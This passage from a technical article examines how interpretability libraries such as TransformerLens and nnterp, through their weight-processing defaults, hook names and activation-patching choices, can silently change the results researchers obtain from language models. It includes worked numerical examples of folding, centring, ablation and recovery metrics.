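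The bugs were silent because Python uses the same notation, `output[0]`, for the first item of a tuple and the first slice of a tensor. Suppose that a researcher runs 32 prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers per position, and writes `output[0][:, -1] = 0` to zero the stream at the last position:

1. Before the change, `output[0]` was the whole tensor, with places for the prompt, the position and the 4,096 numbers. The line zeroed all 4,096 numbers at the last position of every prompt.
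2. After the change, `output[0]` is the first prompt only, with places for the position and the 4,096 numbers. The same line zeroes the last of the 4,096 numbers at every position of that prompt, and leaves the other 31 prompts alone.

Both versions run without errors, but in the second, the output would hardly change, and the researcher could conclude that the layer doesn't matter. Picking an item out of a tuple by its number is an old practice. In Unseal, another interpretability library, users supply the number to the hook functions, and the documentation recommends 2 for the attention patterns of GPT-like models.

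nnterp caught the change on the day it appeared, because it tests each model on loading. It checks that outputs have the expected shapes, that attention probabilities sum to 1, that interventions affect the output, and that skipping layers preserves causality. Dumas describes these as sanity checks and warns that subtle bugs could pass them. The old TransformerLens ran its own code for the layers, so a change in what HuggingFace's layers return shouldn't have affected it. Neither design is simply the safer one. A reimplementation can differ from the original model from the start, while a wrapper can begin to fail after an update that its developers had no part in.

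Attention patterns are the hardest thing for a wrapper to expose. The eager implementation computes and stores the full matrix of attention weights. Faster implementations, such as Flash Attention, never store the full matrix, so a wrapper cannot read it. Both TransformerLens 3.0 and nnterp therefore need the slower eager code to expose attention patterns. nnterp also has to find the right variable inside HuggingFace's code, and Dumas warns that a new release could break this by renaming the variable. Of the 26 model classes he lists as working, four did not yet support attention probabilities.

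The boundary between the two designs isn't strict. For models that use ALiBi, a method of encoding position by adjusting the attention scores, TransformerLens 3.0 reimplements the attention computation so that the HookPoints work, according to TransformerLens' *generalized_components package*. Because TransformerLens 3.0 wraps HuggingFace's code, which controls the loop over layers, users can no longer start a run partway through the model.

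### The new hook names in TransformerLens 3.0

The old names described an activation's role, such as `hook_resid_pre` for the residual stream before a layer. Version 3.0 mostly names activations by the module they enter or leave. For the tenth layer, some of the changes are:

| Activation | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the layer | `blocks.9.hook_resid_pre` | `blocks.9.hook_in` |
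| Queries of the attention heads | `blocks.9.attn.hook_q` | `blocks.9.attn.q.hook_out` |
| Output of the attention layer | `blocks.9.hook_attn_out` | `blocks.9.attn.hook_out` |
| Residual stream between attention and MLP | `blocks.9.hook_resid_mid` | `blocks.9.ln2.hook_in` |
| Output of the MLP | `blocks.9.hook_mlp_out` | `blocks.9.mlp.hook_out` |
| Residual stream leaving the layer | `blocks.9.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.9.hook_out` |

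The TransformerLens maintainers contradict themselves about whether the old names work by default. According to Larson's release note, the old names work through a layer of aliases, and the migration guide reads `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` from a newly loaded model with no further setup. But *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* states that "Legacy aliases register only after compat mode", and the table of names in *The Hook System* is consistent with this.

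The source code, as of June 2026, supports the release note. The library registers the aliases when it loads a model. When a user asks for a hook by name, the library searches a dictionary that includes the aliases and does not check whether compatibility mode is on, so old names should resolve even when the mode is off. A user can confirm this for a particular model by testing whether `"blocks.9.attn.hook_z" in model.hook_dict` is true.

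More importantly, an old name can still work but refer to a different activation. In the old library, `hook_mlp_in` referred to the residual stream before layer normalisation. Compatibility mode restores this meaning if the user also turns on a switch for that hook. Without compatibility mode, the alias refers to the MLP module's input, which in GPT-2 comes after normalisation. An old notebook could therefore run without an error and return different numbers.

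The documentation could mislead users in a similar way. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* gives `attn.hook_out` as the new name for both `hook_attn_out` and `hook_resid_mid`. But `hook_attn_out` is the attention output alone, while `hook_resid_mid` is that output added to the residual stream entering the layer, so one name can't replace both. The alias list in TransformerLens' *generalized_components.block module* maps `hook_resid_mid` to `ln2.hook_in`, which is the sum. Anyone who replaced `hook_resid_mid` by following the first page would study only the attention output while believing it was the whole residual stream.

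A name that matches no hook can be just as misleading. In version 3.0, `run_with_hooks` skips any name it can't find without raising an error. A researcher who misspells `hook_z` while ablating a head therefore gets the output of the unmodified model, which seems to show that the head is unimportant. The same can happen with a correct name on the wrong model. In Pythia, a family of models common in interpretability research, attention and the MLP both read the stream as it enters the layer, so there is no stream between them and no `hook_resid_mid`. A real ablation almost always changes the logits at least slightly, so researchers should be suspicious of a result that is identical to the unmodified run in every digit.

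Larson expects the aliases to last through the 3.x releases and mentions possibly removing them in version 4.0. If they are removed while `run_with_hooks` still ignores unknown names, old notebooks will run to the end without intervening on anything. The old names also appear outside the library. Neuronpedia lists one of Joseph Bloom's sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small under `blocks.2.hook_resid_pre`, so anyone who uses that autoencoder will still need to know what the name means.

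### Do the names shape hypotheses?

A library's names might also influence what researchers think models do. If a library names attention heads but not some other unit, researchers may come to explain behaviour in terms of heads. No published study seems to have tested this directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

Some evidence suggests that the activations a library exposes influence which ones researchers study. The tutorial *How to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability in 50 Lines* describes the TransformerLens cache as containing "almost all internal activations you ever care about", and newcomers who believe this have little reason to look elsewhere. Bloom trained his sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer of GPT-2 small, where TransformerLens already had hook points. The residual stream is also a sensible place to look, since it carries everything one layer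 passes to the next.

A familiar name can also mislead when a model has a different structure from earlier ones. Some newer models use a design called AltUp, in which each layer works on several parallel residual streams. TransformerLens' *altup_block module* exposes the active stream as `hook_resid_pre` and the full stack under a new name, `hook_in`. Someone who used `hook_resid_pre` out of habit would see a single ordinary residual stream and could easily miss the others.

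The history of the field counts against a strong version of the claim. Wang and colleagues were analysing attention heads while TransformerLens was still taking shape, so existing interest in heads may explain the library's names at least as well as the reverse. Sparse autoencoder features weren't on any library's list of hook points when researchers began to study them. Bayat Makou and colleagues patched individual heads with software built on nnterp, even though nnterp has no uniform name for a head's output.

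Missing names therefore look like an inconvenience that determined researchers overcome. They could still influence people who are undecided about what to study. Comparing the topics of published TransformerLens and nnterp papers would be poor evidence of this, because researchers often choose a library to suit a question they already have. A better test would randomly assign libraries to people, such as students on a course, ask them all to explain the same behaviour in the same model, and compare the hypotheses they propose.

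## How loading defaults change the activations that are studied

In TransformerLens, the effect of setting head 9.9's z to zero depends on how the model was loaded. It removes the head's entire contribution if the model has GPT-2's original weights, but leaves a constant part of it if the model has the library's adjusted weights. Before version 3.0, users who loaded a model in the usual way, through the HookedTransformer class, got the adjusted weights by default.

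The 2.x documentation, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, lists four adjustments as defaults:

1. Fold the scale and shift of each layer normalisation into the weights that come next.
2. Centre the weights that write to the residual stream, so that their outputs have a mean of zero.
3. Centre the unembedding matrix, so that the logits have a mean of zero.
4. Move each attention head's value bias into the output bias of its layer.

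None of these affects the probability of any next token, apart from rounding. The derivations, in TransformerLens' *further comments*, also show which activations do change.

### Folding layer normalisation into the next weights

Let x be the vector in the residual stream, m its mean and s its standard deviation, and let w and b be the learned scale and shift of the layer normalisation. In GPT-2, the normalised vector always goes into a linear layer with weights W and bias B. That layer may compute queries, keys, values, the MLP's hidden numbers or the logits, and in each case

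[((x − m)/s) ⊙ w + b] W + B = ((x − m)/s) W′ + B′.

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element, W′ is W with its i-th row multiplied by the i-th element of w, and B′ = B + bW. HookedTransformer stores W′ and B′ in place of W and B, so the normalisation only subtracts and divides.

In a scalar example, suppose the value after division is 2, w = 3, b = 1, W = 5 and B = 4. The original model computes (2 × 3 + 1) × 5 + 4 = 39. After folding, W′ = 15 and B′ = 9, and the model computes 2 × 15 + 9 = 39. The linear layer's output is the same, but the output of the normalisation has changed from 7 to 2.

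HookedTransformer also subtracts the mean of each column of W′ from that column. The numbers in (x − m)/s sum to zero, so subtracting the same number from every weight in a column doesn't change the result.

Folding was meant to prevent the common mistake of multiplying the residual stream directly by an MLP's weights and forgetting the normalisation in between. After folding, only the division by s is nonlinear. The developers suggest that researchers can usually treat s as a constant, but should be more careful when a circuit supplies a large share of the stream.

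### Centring the weights that write to the residual stream

HookedTransformer adjusts the weights and biases of the embeddings, attention heads and MLPs so that every vector they add to the residual stream has a mean of zero. This changes the stream from x to x − m, where m is the mean of x's components. Every layer that reads the stream still receives the same input, because layer normalisation would have subtracted m anyway.

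Take two streams with only three numbers each, (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1):

- Before centring, their dot product is 11 and each has length √14, so their cosine similarity is 11/14, or 0.79.
- Both have a mean of 2, so centring turns them into (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1). The dot product is now −1 and each length is √2, which gives a cosine similarity of −0.5.
- Layer normalisation without its learned scale and shift gives about (1.22, −1.22, 0) and (0, 1.22, −1.22), whichever version it starts from.

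The two streams look similar with the original weights but point in partly opposite directions with centred weights. The model processes the streams the same way with either set of weights. For a layer-norm model, the similarity measured with centred weights is arguably more informative, because it leaves out a component that no later layer can use.

Centring also changes lengths. For a stream of n numbers with mean m, ‖x‖² = ‖x − m‖² + nm², which for the first vector is 14 = 2 + 3 × 2². How much centring matters in a real model therefore depends on the size of nm² relative to ‖x − m‖².

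### Centring the unembedding

Subtracting a constant c from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it divides each logit's exponential and the sum of the exponentials by e^c. HookedTransformer shifts the logits this way so that they average zero over the vocabulary.

Suppose a vocabulary has three words, with logits of 12 for "Mary", 9 for "John" and 3 for "the". The mean is 8, so centring gives 4, 1 and −5, and the logit for "Mary" is still 3 higher than the logit for "John". Centring subtracts the same constant from every logit, so it would not change Wang and colleagues' average logit difference of 3.56 on IOI.

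A score based on one logit is less reliable. Suppose that patching a head raises all three logits by 2, which leaves every probability unchanged. With the original weights, the logit of "Mary" rises from 12 to 14, so the patch seems to have helped. The centred unembedding reflects the probabilities better because it keeps this logit at 4.

### Moving value biases out of the heads

Each of the values that an attention head averages to get z includes a value bias, b_V. Because the attention weights sum to one, the bias passes through the average unchanged:

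z = Σ a_j (v_j + b_V) = Σ a_j v_j + b_V,

where a_j is the attention weight on position j and v_j is the value without its bias. The head contributes the same b_V wherever it attends. HookedTransformer therefore sets b_V to zero and adds b_V W_O to the layer's output bias b_O, where W_O is the head's output matrix.

To illustrate the effect with single numbers again, let the attention weights be 0.25 and 0.75, the values 4 and 8, b_V = 3, W_O = 2 and b_O = 1.

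| | Original weights | After moving the value bias |
|---|---|---|
| z | 1 + 6 + 3 = 10 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| Output bias | 1 | 1 + 3 × 2 = 7 |
| Layer output | 10 × 2 + 1 = 21 | 7 × 2 + 7 = 21 |
| Layer output with z set to zero | 1 | 7 |

The layers give the same output until they are ablated. Zeroing z then gives 1 in nnsight, which leaves the weights unchanged, and 7 in an older TransformerLens notebook, where the loading defaults change them.

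Both experiments are legitimate. Zeroing the original z is close to deleting the head, including its bias, so it seems better suited to testing whether the model can do without the head. Zeroing z after the bias has been moved out of it removes only what depends on the prompt, and later layers still receive the constant they received during training. This seems better suited to studying what information the head moves.

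Other interventions on z avoid the problem. If z averages 12 over many prompts with the original weights, it averages 9 after the bias has moved, and replacing z with its average gives a layer output of 25 in both cases. Patching in z from another prompt also has the same effect in both versions, as long as the researcher saves and inserts that z in the same version. Zeroing the output of the whole attention layer is safe too, because that output already includes b_O.

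Zeroing a head can also leave a constant behind in models without value biases. GPT-Neo has no value biases, but its layer normalisation has a shift. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, the library creates biases of zero for such a model and folds the shift into them. The fourth step then moves the resulting value bias into b_O, where it remains when the head is zeroed.

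### Models with RMSNorm and other exceptions

Llama, Mistral and many other recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the stream by the square root of its mean squared value, without subtracting the mean or adding a shift. The library can still fold in the learned scale, but centring the stream would change what the next layer receives. For example, RMSNorm turns (3, 1, 2) into about (1.39, 0.46, 0.93), but it turns the centred vector (1, −1, 0) into about (1.22, −1.22, 0). The extra centring of the reading weights is wrong for the same reason. Centring the unembedding is still valid, as is moving value biases in models that have them.

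TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), a listing of the source code, shows further exceptions:

- Some models squeeze their logits into a fixed range, an operation called softcapping. Adding a constant before softcapping changes the probabilities, so the library doesn't centre the unembedding.
- OLMo 2 normalises the output of each layer instead of its input, so the library neither folds the normalisation nor centres the stream.
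- In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many alternative MLPs, the library doesn't fold the normalisation.

In each case, the library logs a warning and continues. Two models loaded by the same command can therefore be processed differently. If a researcher compares the lengths of residual stream vectors in GPT-2 and Llama, only the Llama lengths include the mean.

Rounding also weakens the guarantee that outputs stay the same. The developers advise against processing weights in reduced precision. Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive because a tiny error can send a token to a different expert. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports tests of one such model, Mixtral, in half precision, where the absolute error in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. This is small next to typical logit differences, but the developers still recommend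 that users of mixture-of-experts models skip the processing.

A larger discrepancy may come from a bug. Gemma, for example, multiplies its embeddings by a constant, and anyone adding such a model to TransformerLens has to build the constant into the weights before processing. TransformerLens' *Contributing* warns that the results are otherwise wrong. It also suggests repeating the comparison in 64-bit arithmetic to tell bugs from rounding. A discrepancy caused by rounding should shrink by about eight orders of magnitude, while one caused by a bug should stay about the same size.

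### Which analyses change

For a layer-norm model such as GPT-2, the derivations imply the following.

| Quantity or analysis | Does processing change it? | Step responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities and logit differences | No | |
| Attention patterns and MLP neuron activations | No | |
| Patching or mean-ablating a head's z | No, if all values come from one version | |
| Logit of a single token | Yes | Centring the unembedding |
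| Lengths and cosine similarities in the residual stream | Yes | Centring the writing weights |
| Output of layer normalisation | Yes | Folding its scale and shift |
| Size of weight matrices | Yes | Folding and centring |
| Zero ablation of a single head | Yes | Moving value biases |
| Sparse autoencoders and probes used on the other version | Possibly | Centring, folding or moving value biases, depending on the activation |

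The table includes sparse autoencoders because they learn from one version's activations. If an autoencoder is trained on centred streams and then given uncentred ones, each of its inputs has an extra m added. This shifts each feature's score by m times the sum of that feature's input weights, so a feature could turn on or off even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

Default processing can affect how a real result is interpreted. In *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found that the length of the residual stream in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or roughly fivefold in all. They used TransformerLens's defaults and mention in a footnote that their streams therefore have a mean of zero. With the original weights, the standard deviation of the stream would grow at the same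 rate, but the length might not, because it would also depend on how the mean changes from layer to layer.

Heimersheim and Turner also looked for the cause of the growth, and found that the product of each head's value and output matrices grows at about the same rate as the attention output. But the library had folded the scale of layer normalisation into the value matrices, and they note in another footnote that some or all of the apparent growth in attention weights might come from that scale. They were unusually careful to say so, and a reader who saw only the plot would have no reason to suspect it.

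Some analyses are easier with processed weights. One is direct logit attribution, which divides a logit or a logit difference among the components that wrote to the residual stream by multiplying each component's output by the unembedding. The TransformerLens guide to compatibility mode recommends processing the weights first and calls attributions from raw weights "different (wrong)". They are wrong if the researcher forgets the scale of the final layer normalisation. If the researcher applies the scale and the centring by hand, each MLP gets the same attribution of a logit difference as it would with processed weights. The attribution to an attention head can still differ, because processing moves the head's value bias into the layer's output bias.

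The tuned lens, which estimates what a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer, needs the opposite setting, so no single default could have suited both analyses. The Tuned Lens tutorial loads GPT-2 with folding disabled because the tool applies the final layer normalisation itself.

### The automatic start-of-text token

HookedTransformer adds a beginning-of-sequence token to the model's input by default. Unlike weight processing, this changes the input, so it can change every activation and the output probabilities.

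Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to "Mary" and 40% to other words without the extra token. If the extra token gets half of the head's attention and the other attention scores stay the same, "Mary" gets 30% and the other words 20%. In general, each old weight a becomes (1 − a₀)a, where a₀ is the weight on the extra token. The other scores won't stay exactly the same in GPT-2, because the extra token shifts every word by one position and so changes its position embedding.

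Without the beginning-of-sequence token, attention heads that attend to the first position when inactive tend to lose information about whatever word is there. This loss matters little in an IOI prompt that begins with "When", but could matter more in one that begins with a name. The developers write that adding the token "empirically seems to give better results", but they don't report a measurement.

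The start-of-text token also shifts the numbering of positions. In "When John and Mary went to the store", "Mary" is at position 3 if numbering starts from zero, but at position 4 if the token is added. A researcher who patches position 3 with the token present patches "and" instead. The token also affects averages over positions. Heimersheim and Turner excluded its position from theirs because the norm of the residual stream there follows a completely different curve.

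As of May 2026, HookedTransformer still added a beginning-of-sequence token by default, with exceptions for particular models such as BLOOM. TransformerBridge, which replaces HookedTransformer in version 3.0, handles this setting separately for each model. TransformerLens's instructions to contributors are to run the model's own tokenizer on the word "hello", turn the setting on if a beginning-of-sequence token comes first, and otherwise leave it unset. The instructions don't specify what happens when it is unset, so it is worth checking the output of `model.to_tokens(prompt)` before choosing positions to patch. The setting has no effect on prompts supplied as token numbers, so two notebooks that use the same class and the same sentence can still differ in whether the token is present.

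### What changed in TransformerLens 3.0

TransformerBridge keeps HuggingFace's weights unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which applies all four steps and lets the user turn each one off. Larson presents the new default as part of the move to wrapping HuggingFace's models and does not argue that the old processing was a mistake. The default therefore seems to have changed because the software's design changed, with little sign that researchers had changed their minds about which activations to study.

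Larson's announcement and the TransformerLens migration guide both list three steps that HookedTransformer applied by default, but neither mentions that it also moved value biases by default, as the 2.x documentation shows. A researcher who restored only the three listed steps by hand would reproduce the old residual stream but not the old results of zero-ablating heads.

HookedTransformer still works in version 3.0 with its old defaults, but Larson intends to remove it in the next major version. Until then, reporting only "TransformerLens 3.0" doesn't identify which weights were studied. To make the work repeatable, a paper also has to state the loading class, which processing steps were applied and which the library skipped for that model, the numerical precision, whether the input began with a start-of-text token, and the exact version of the model's weights. One sentence can cover all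 of this: "We loaded `openai-community/gpt2` (revision given in the code) with TransformerBridge in TransformerLens 3.0, in 32-bit precision, with compatibility mode and all four processing steps, and added no start-of-text token."

There is no well-known case of a published conclusion changing when someone repeated the work with the other weights or without the extra token. This is only weak reassurance, because finding such a case requires running both versions, and most papers report one. The two versions differ algebraically, but the difference may not be large. For a zero ablation, its size depends on how much the head's value bias contributes to the behaviour under study. Loading GPT-2 small both ways and repeating the ablation takes a few minutes, and older claims that rest on zeroing single heads would be the most useful to check.

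## Choices of direction, replacement value and metric in activation patching

Researchers usually call the three runs of activation patching clean, corrupted and patched. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour under study (in the earlier example, it ends "John bought flowers for"), and the corrupted prompt is nearly identical but has a different correct answer ("Mary bought flowers for"). That example put a clean activation into the corrupted run, but the reverse is also possible. A researcher must choose which run receives the activation, what value to put in and how to score the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found little consensus on such choices and showed that they can change which parts of a model seem to matter.

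### What the TransformerLens helpers fix

TransformerLens has a set of helper functions for patching. This code patches every attention head of GPT-2 small in turn:

```python
from transformer_lens import patching

def recovery(logits):
    diff = logits[0, -1, mary] - logits[0, -1, john]
    return (diff - diff_corrupted) / (diff_clean - diff_corrupted)

effects = patching.get_act_patch_attn_head_out_all_pos(
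    model, corrupted_tokens, clean_cache, recovery
)
```

For each of the 144 heads, the helper runs the model on the corrupted prompt, replaces the head's z at every position with its z from the clean run, and passes the logits to `recovery`. The source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py* (2025) has similar helpers for the residual stream, attention layer and MLP outputs, and the heads' queries, keys, values and attention patterns.

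The helpers specify the direction (clean into corrupted) and the replacement value (the saved clean activation) only through the names of their arguments, and they don't check which prompt is which. A user who swaps the two prompts patches in the opposite direction, and one who supplies the clean prompt and a cache of zeros performs a zero ablation.

They also copy each activation to the same position in the other prompt. If the clean prompt has more tokens than the corrupted one, a helper that patches the residual stream position by position will run without an error but pair up the wrong words. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models cope with damaged inputs, avoided this problem by patching only prompts whose corruption kept the number of tokens the same, so it has no patching results for two of the kinds of damage it studied.

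The metric has no default, so users must write a function like `recovery`. The code comments give the loss and the logit difference as examples. If most users choose the logit difference, it is not because the helpers require it.

### Restoring a behaviour or breaking it

Heimersheim and Nanda define denoising as patching a clean activation into the corrupted run, and noising as patching a corrupted activation into the clean run. Neither has to involve random noise. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

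They illustrate the difference with a component C that depends on two others, A and B. In the table, 1 stands for a clean value and 0 for a corrupted one.

| Run | A | B | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A researcher can reach the patched row by denoising A or by noising B. Denoising compares the row with the corrupted run, and noising compares it with the clean run. In the AND circuit, the patched output equals the corrupted one, so denoising A seems to do nothing while noising B destroys the behaviour. In the OR circuit, denoising A restores the behaviour completely and noising B has no effect. (Heimersheim and Nanda's passage on the OR circuit twice prints "denoising" where the argument requires "noising".)

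In real models, a head that depends on an earlier head forms something like an AND, and the name movers and their backups in the IOI circuit form something like an OR. Backup is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which it made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the other 30% would still be visible under noising.

Denoising can also miss the early parts of a circuit. In an invented example, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words' embeddings, but denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean value already reflects everything that came before it.

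The difference between denoising and noising tends to be hard to see in IOI. When the two prompts differ only in which name is repeated, the model uses the same circuit for both, and Nanda observes in *How to Think About Activation Patching* that either could serve as the clean one. Patching an activation from the first prompt into the second is denoising if the first is called clean, and noising if the second is. If a dataset contains every pair in both orders, the two directions consist of the same patched runs and give the same average recovery. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) makes the same point about prompts that flip a model between short-term and long-term preferences, and reports the two flips separately. Nanda suggests considering a corrupted prompt with a third name, "John and Mary ... Charlie", which doesn't need the IOI circuit.

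Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the AND/OR argument on GPT-2 small in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They ran three automatic circuit-finding methods in both directions, and labelled connections AND if only noising found them, OR if only denoising did, and additive if both did. They then removed one or two connections leading into the same component on IOI. As the labels predict, removing a second AND connection added little to the damage from the first, removing a single OR connection did little damage, and removing two additive connections did clearly more damage than removing one.

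Chen and colleagues also combined the two directions on IOI and two other tasks. Removing the resulting circuits impaired the model more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone, which suggests that noising had missed some backup paths. But the combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour no better when run on their own, and the researchers concede that this makes it hard to call them superior. Sorting the connections also requires the two directions to yield circuits of similar size. If noising returns far more connections, some additive ones will be mislabelled as AND. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) has since used the same three categories.

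### Where the replacement value comes from

Researchers can put zeros or averages straight into the clean run without a second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda consider an average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, instead propose the constant that minimises the ablated model's expected loss.

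Patching in a value from a matched prompt tests for a narrower set of components than zero ablation does. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that respond to the change of person. It doesn't find components that establish that the answer is a country, because they do the same thing in both runs. Zero ablation could disrupt either kind.

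Ablation and patching can therefore disagree about the same component. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) uses a simplified model in which patching a component changes a score in proportion to the difference between the component's values on the two prompts, while deleting it changes the score in proportion to its value on one prompt. If a component has the value 5 on the clean prompt and 4 on the corrupted one, patching changes its value by 1 and deleting it from the corrupted run changes its value by 4. Neither effect limits the other without further assumptions. This makes Bayat Makou and colleagues' opposite results for the name movers less surprising, though their ablation also removed three heads at once.

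Adding Gaussian noise to token embeddings is one way to produce the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues introduced this method in the 2022 ROME paper, which studies how GPT models recall facts. To corrupt "The Eiffel Tower is in", they add noise to the embeddings of "The Eiffel Tower", with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. They then restore clean activations to see which ones bring back "Paris". The method works on any prompt, whereas using a matched prompt instead, such as "The Colosseum is in", requires both prompts to have the same number of tokens.

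Zhang and Nanda compared noise with matched prompts on several tasks. For factual recall, they used 145 pairs of prompts and GPT-2 XL, and restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLPs at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with Meng and colleagues' conclusion that early-middle MLPs contribute most. With matched prompts, the peak was hardly visible. When they varied the number of neighbouring layers, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as matched prompts did. On some arithmetic tasks, however, matched prompts gave clearer results.

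On IOI, they corrupted the second "John" in 500 prompts and patched one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. With probability as the metric, corrupting with matched prompts revealed three of the four S-inhibition heads, one of the three name movers and neither of the two duplicate token heads. Corrupting with noise revealed two S-inhibition heads, no name movers and one duplicate token head.

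Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike any in its training data. The name movers normally put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". With a matched prompt, they attend in the same way to the other name, but with noise they put 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on the first "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the full logit difference with matched prompts but only about half with noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it comes from one circuit, but it is a good reason to prefer matched prompts when they are available.

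Researchers who use matched prompts must still choose which words to change. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John", almost every technique they tried found all three name movers. Which words they corrupted therefore affected this result more than whether they used noise or matched prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring a model and a wide range of changes for confirming a circuit.

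### How to score the patched run

Researchers often report a patching effect as the share of the clean behaviour that it restores:

recovery = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted),

where m is the metric. Suppose that "Mary" and "John" are the only possible next tokens, and that the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The probability of "Mary" is 1/(1 + e^−D), where D is the logit difference. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far a run's output probabilities P are from the clean ones, as the sum of P_clean log(P_clean/P) over all tokens.

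| Metric | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 | −2 | 1 | 50% |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.982 | 0.119 | 0.731 | 71% |
| Log probability of "Mary" | −0.018 | −2.127 | −0.313 | 86% |
| KL divergence from clean run | 0 | 2.001 | 0.241 | 88% |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The same patched run can therefore be reported as anything from half to full recovery. Each figure is correct, but a reader who sees only "88% recovery" could easily think that the component is responsible for most of the behavior.

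Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logit difference is a nearly linear function of the stream. A component that adds 3 to the logit difference does so regardless of what the other components contribute. The same increase raises the probability by 61 percentage points if the logit difference starts at −2, but by less than 2 points if it starts at 4. The logit difference is also unaffected by components that raise the logits of all names equally, which researchers studying IOI usually want to exclude.

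Zhang and Nanda add that measuring probability can hide components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two "negative name mover" heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the logit of "Mary". In the corrupted run, the probability of "Mary" was already 0.03, so no patch could reduce it by more than 0.03. Head 11.10 reduced it by 0.022, below the detection threshold of 0.027. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005, and they could no longer detect either head using probability but still detected both using logit difference.

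The logit difference can mislead too. If a patch damages the model so badly that "Mary" and "John" become equally likely, the logit difference rises from −2 to 0. This counts as 33% recovery even though the patch restored no information. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately. They also recommend computing several metrics, which takes little extra compute once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

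Dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs can also inflate recovery when the gap is small. If the logit difference is 0.1 in the clean run and −0.1 in the corrupted run, a patch that raises it to 0.5 has a recovery of 300%. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) discards pairs with small gaps, which left 229 of 256 on one task. Discarding them is sensible, but few readers would think to ask what the cut-off was.

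Researchers also use the term "logit difference" for different quantities when there are more than two answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) subtracts the mean logit of nine alternatives from the logit of the original answer. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) objects that a simple logit difference overlooks components that help by lowering the logits of wrong answers. That is true if the metric is the change in the right answer's logit alone, but the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" increases when the logit of "John" falls.

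The choice of metric doesn't always matter. *Weight Patching* (2026) compares KL divergence with a score based on the model's internal vectors, on one task in Llama-3.1-8B, and finds nearly identical maps of the important heads and neurons. The comparison didn't include the logit difference, so it only partly tests the usual advice.

### Attribution patching

Patching every head of GPT-2 small takes 144 patched runs, and patching every head at each position of a 15-token prompt takes 2,160. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, gives the formula for patching clean activations into a corrupted run:

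change in m ≈ Σ (a_clean − a_corrupted) × ∂m/∂a,

where a is one number in the activation, the sum runs over all its numbers, and ∂m/∂a is the gradient in the corrupted run. The gradient states how fast the metric changes as a changes. A forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass on the corrupted prompt gives the gradients for the entire model.

The method assumes the metric changes at a constant rate between the corrupted and clean values. In the example with two tokens, suppose the patch raises the logit difference linearly from −2 to 1. If the metric is the logit difference, the estimate is exact. If it is probability, the gradient at −2 predicts a rise of 0.31, but the true rise is 0.61. Nanda's formula therefore works better with the logit difference, which he recommends for other reasons.

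The direction also matters because it determines where the researcher takes the gradient. If a patch lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1, the gradient at 4 predicts that the probability will fall by 0.05, but it actually falls by 0.25. According to Chen and colleagues, gradient estimates entirely miss OR connections under noising and AND connections under denoising, whereas slower methods can recover some of them. Gradient estimates fail in a similar way when a head gives nearly all its attention to one token. Small changes then hardly affect the attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero even if a full patch would redirect the head. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) attributes this observation to a 2024 paper on a corrected method, AtP*.

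Another correction, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. RelP replaces the gradient with a different backward signal and needs only one backward pass. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses both to score all components at once. Attribution methods were among the best at locating circuits in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, despite their known failures. It still makes sense to check the highest-scoring components with real patches.

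### What newcomers learn to do

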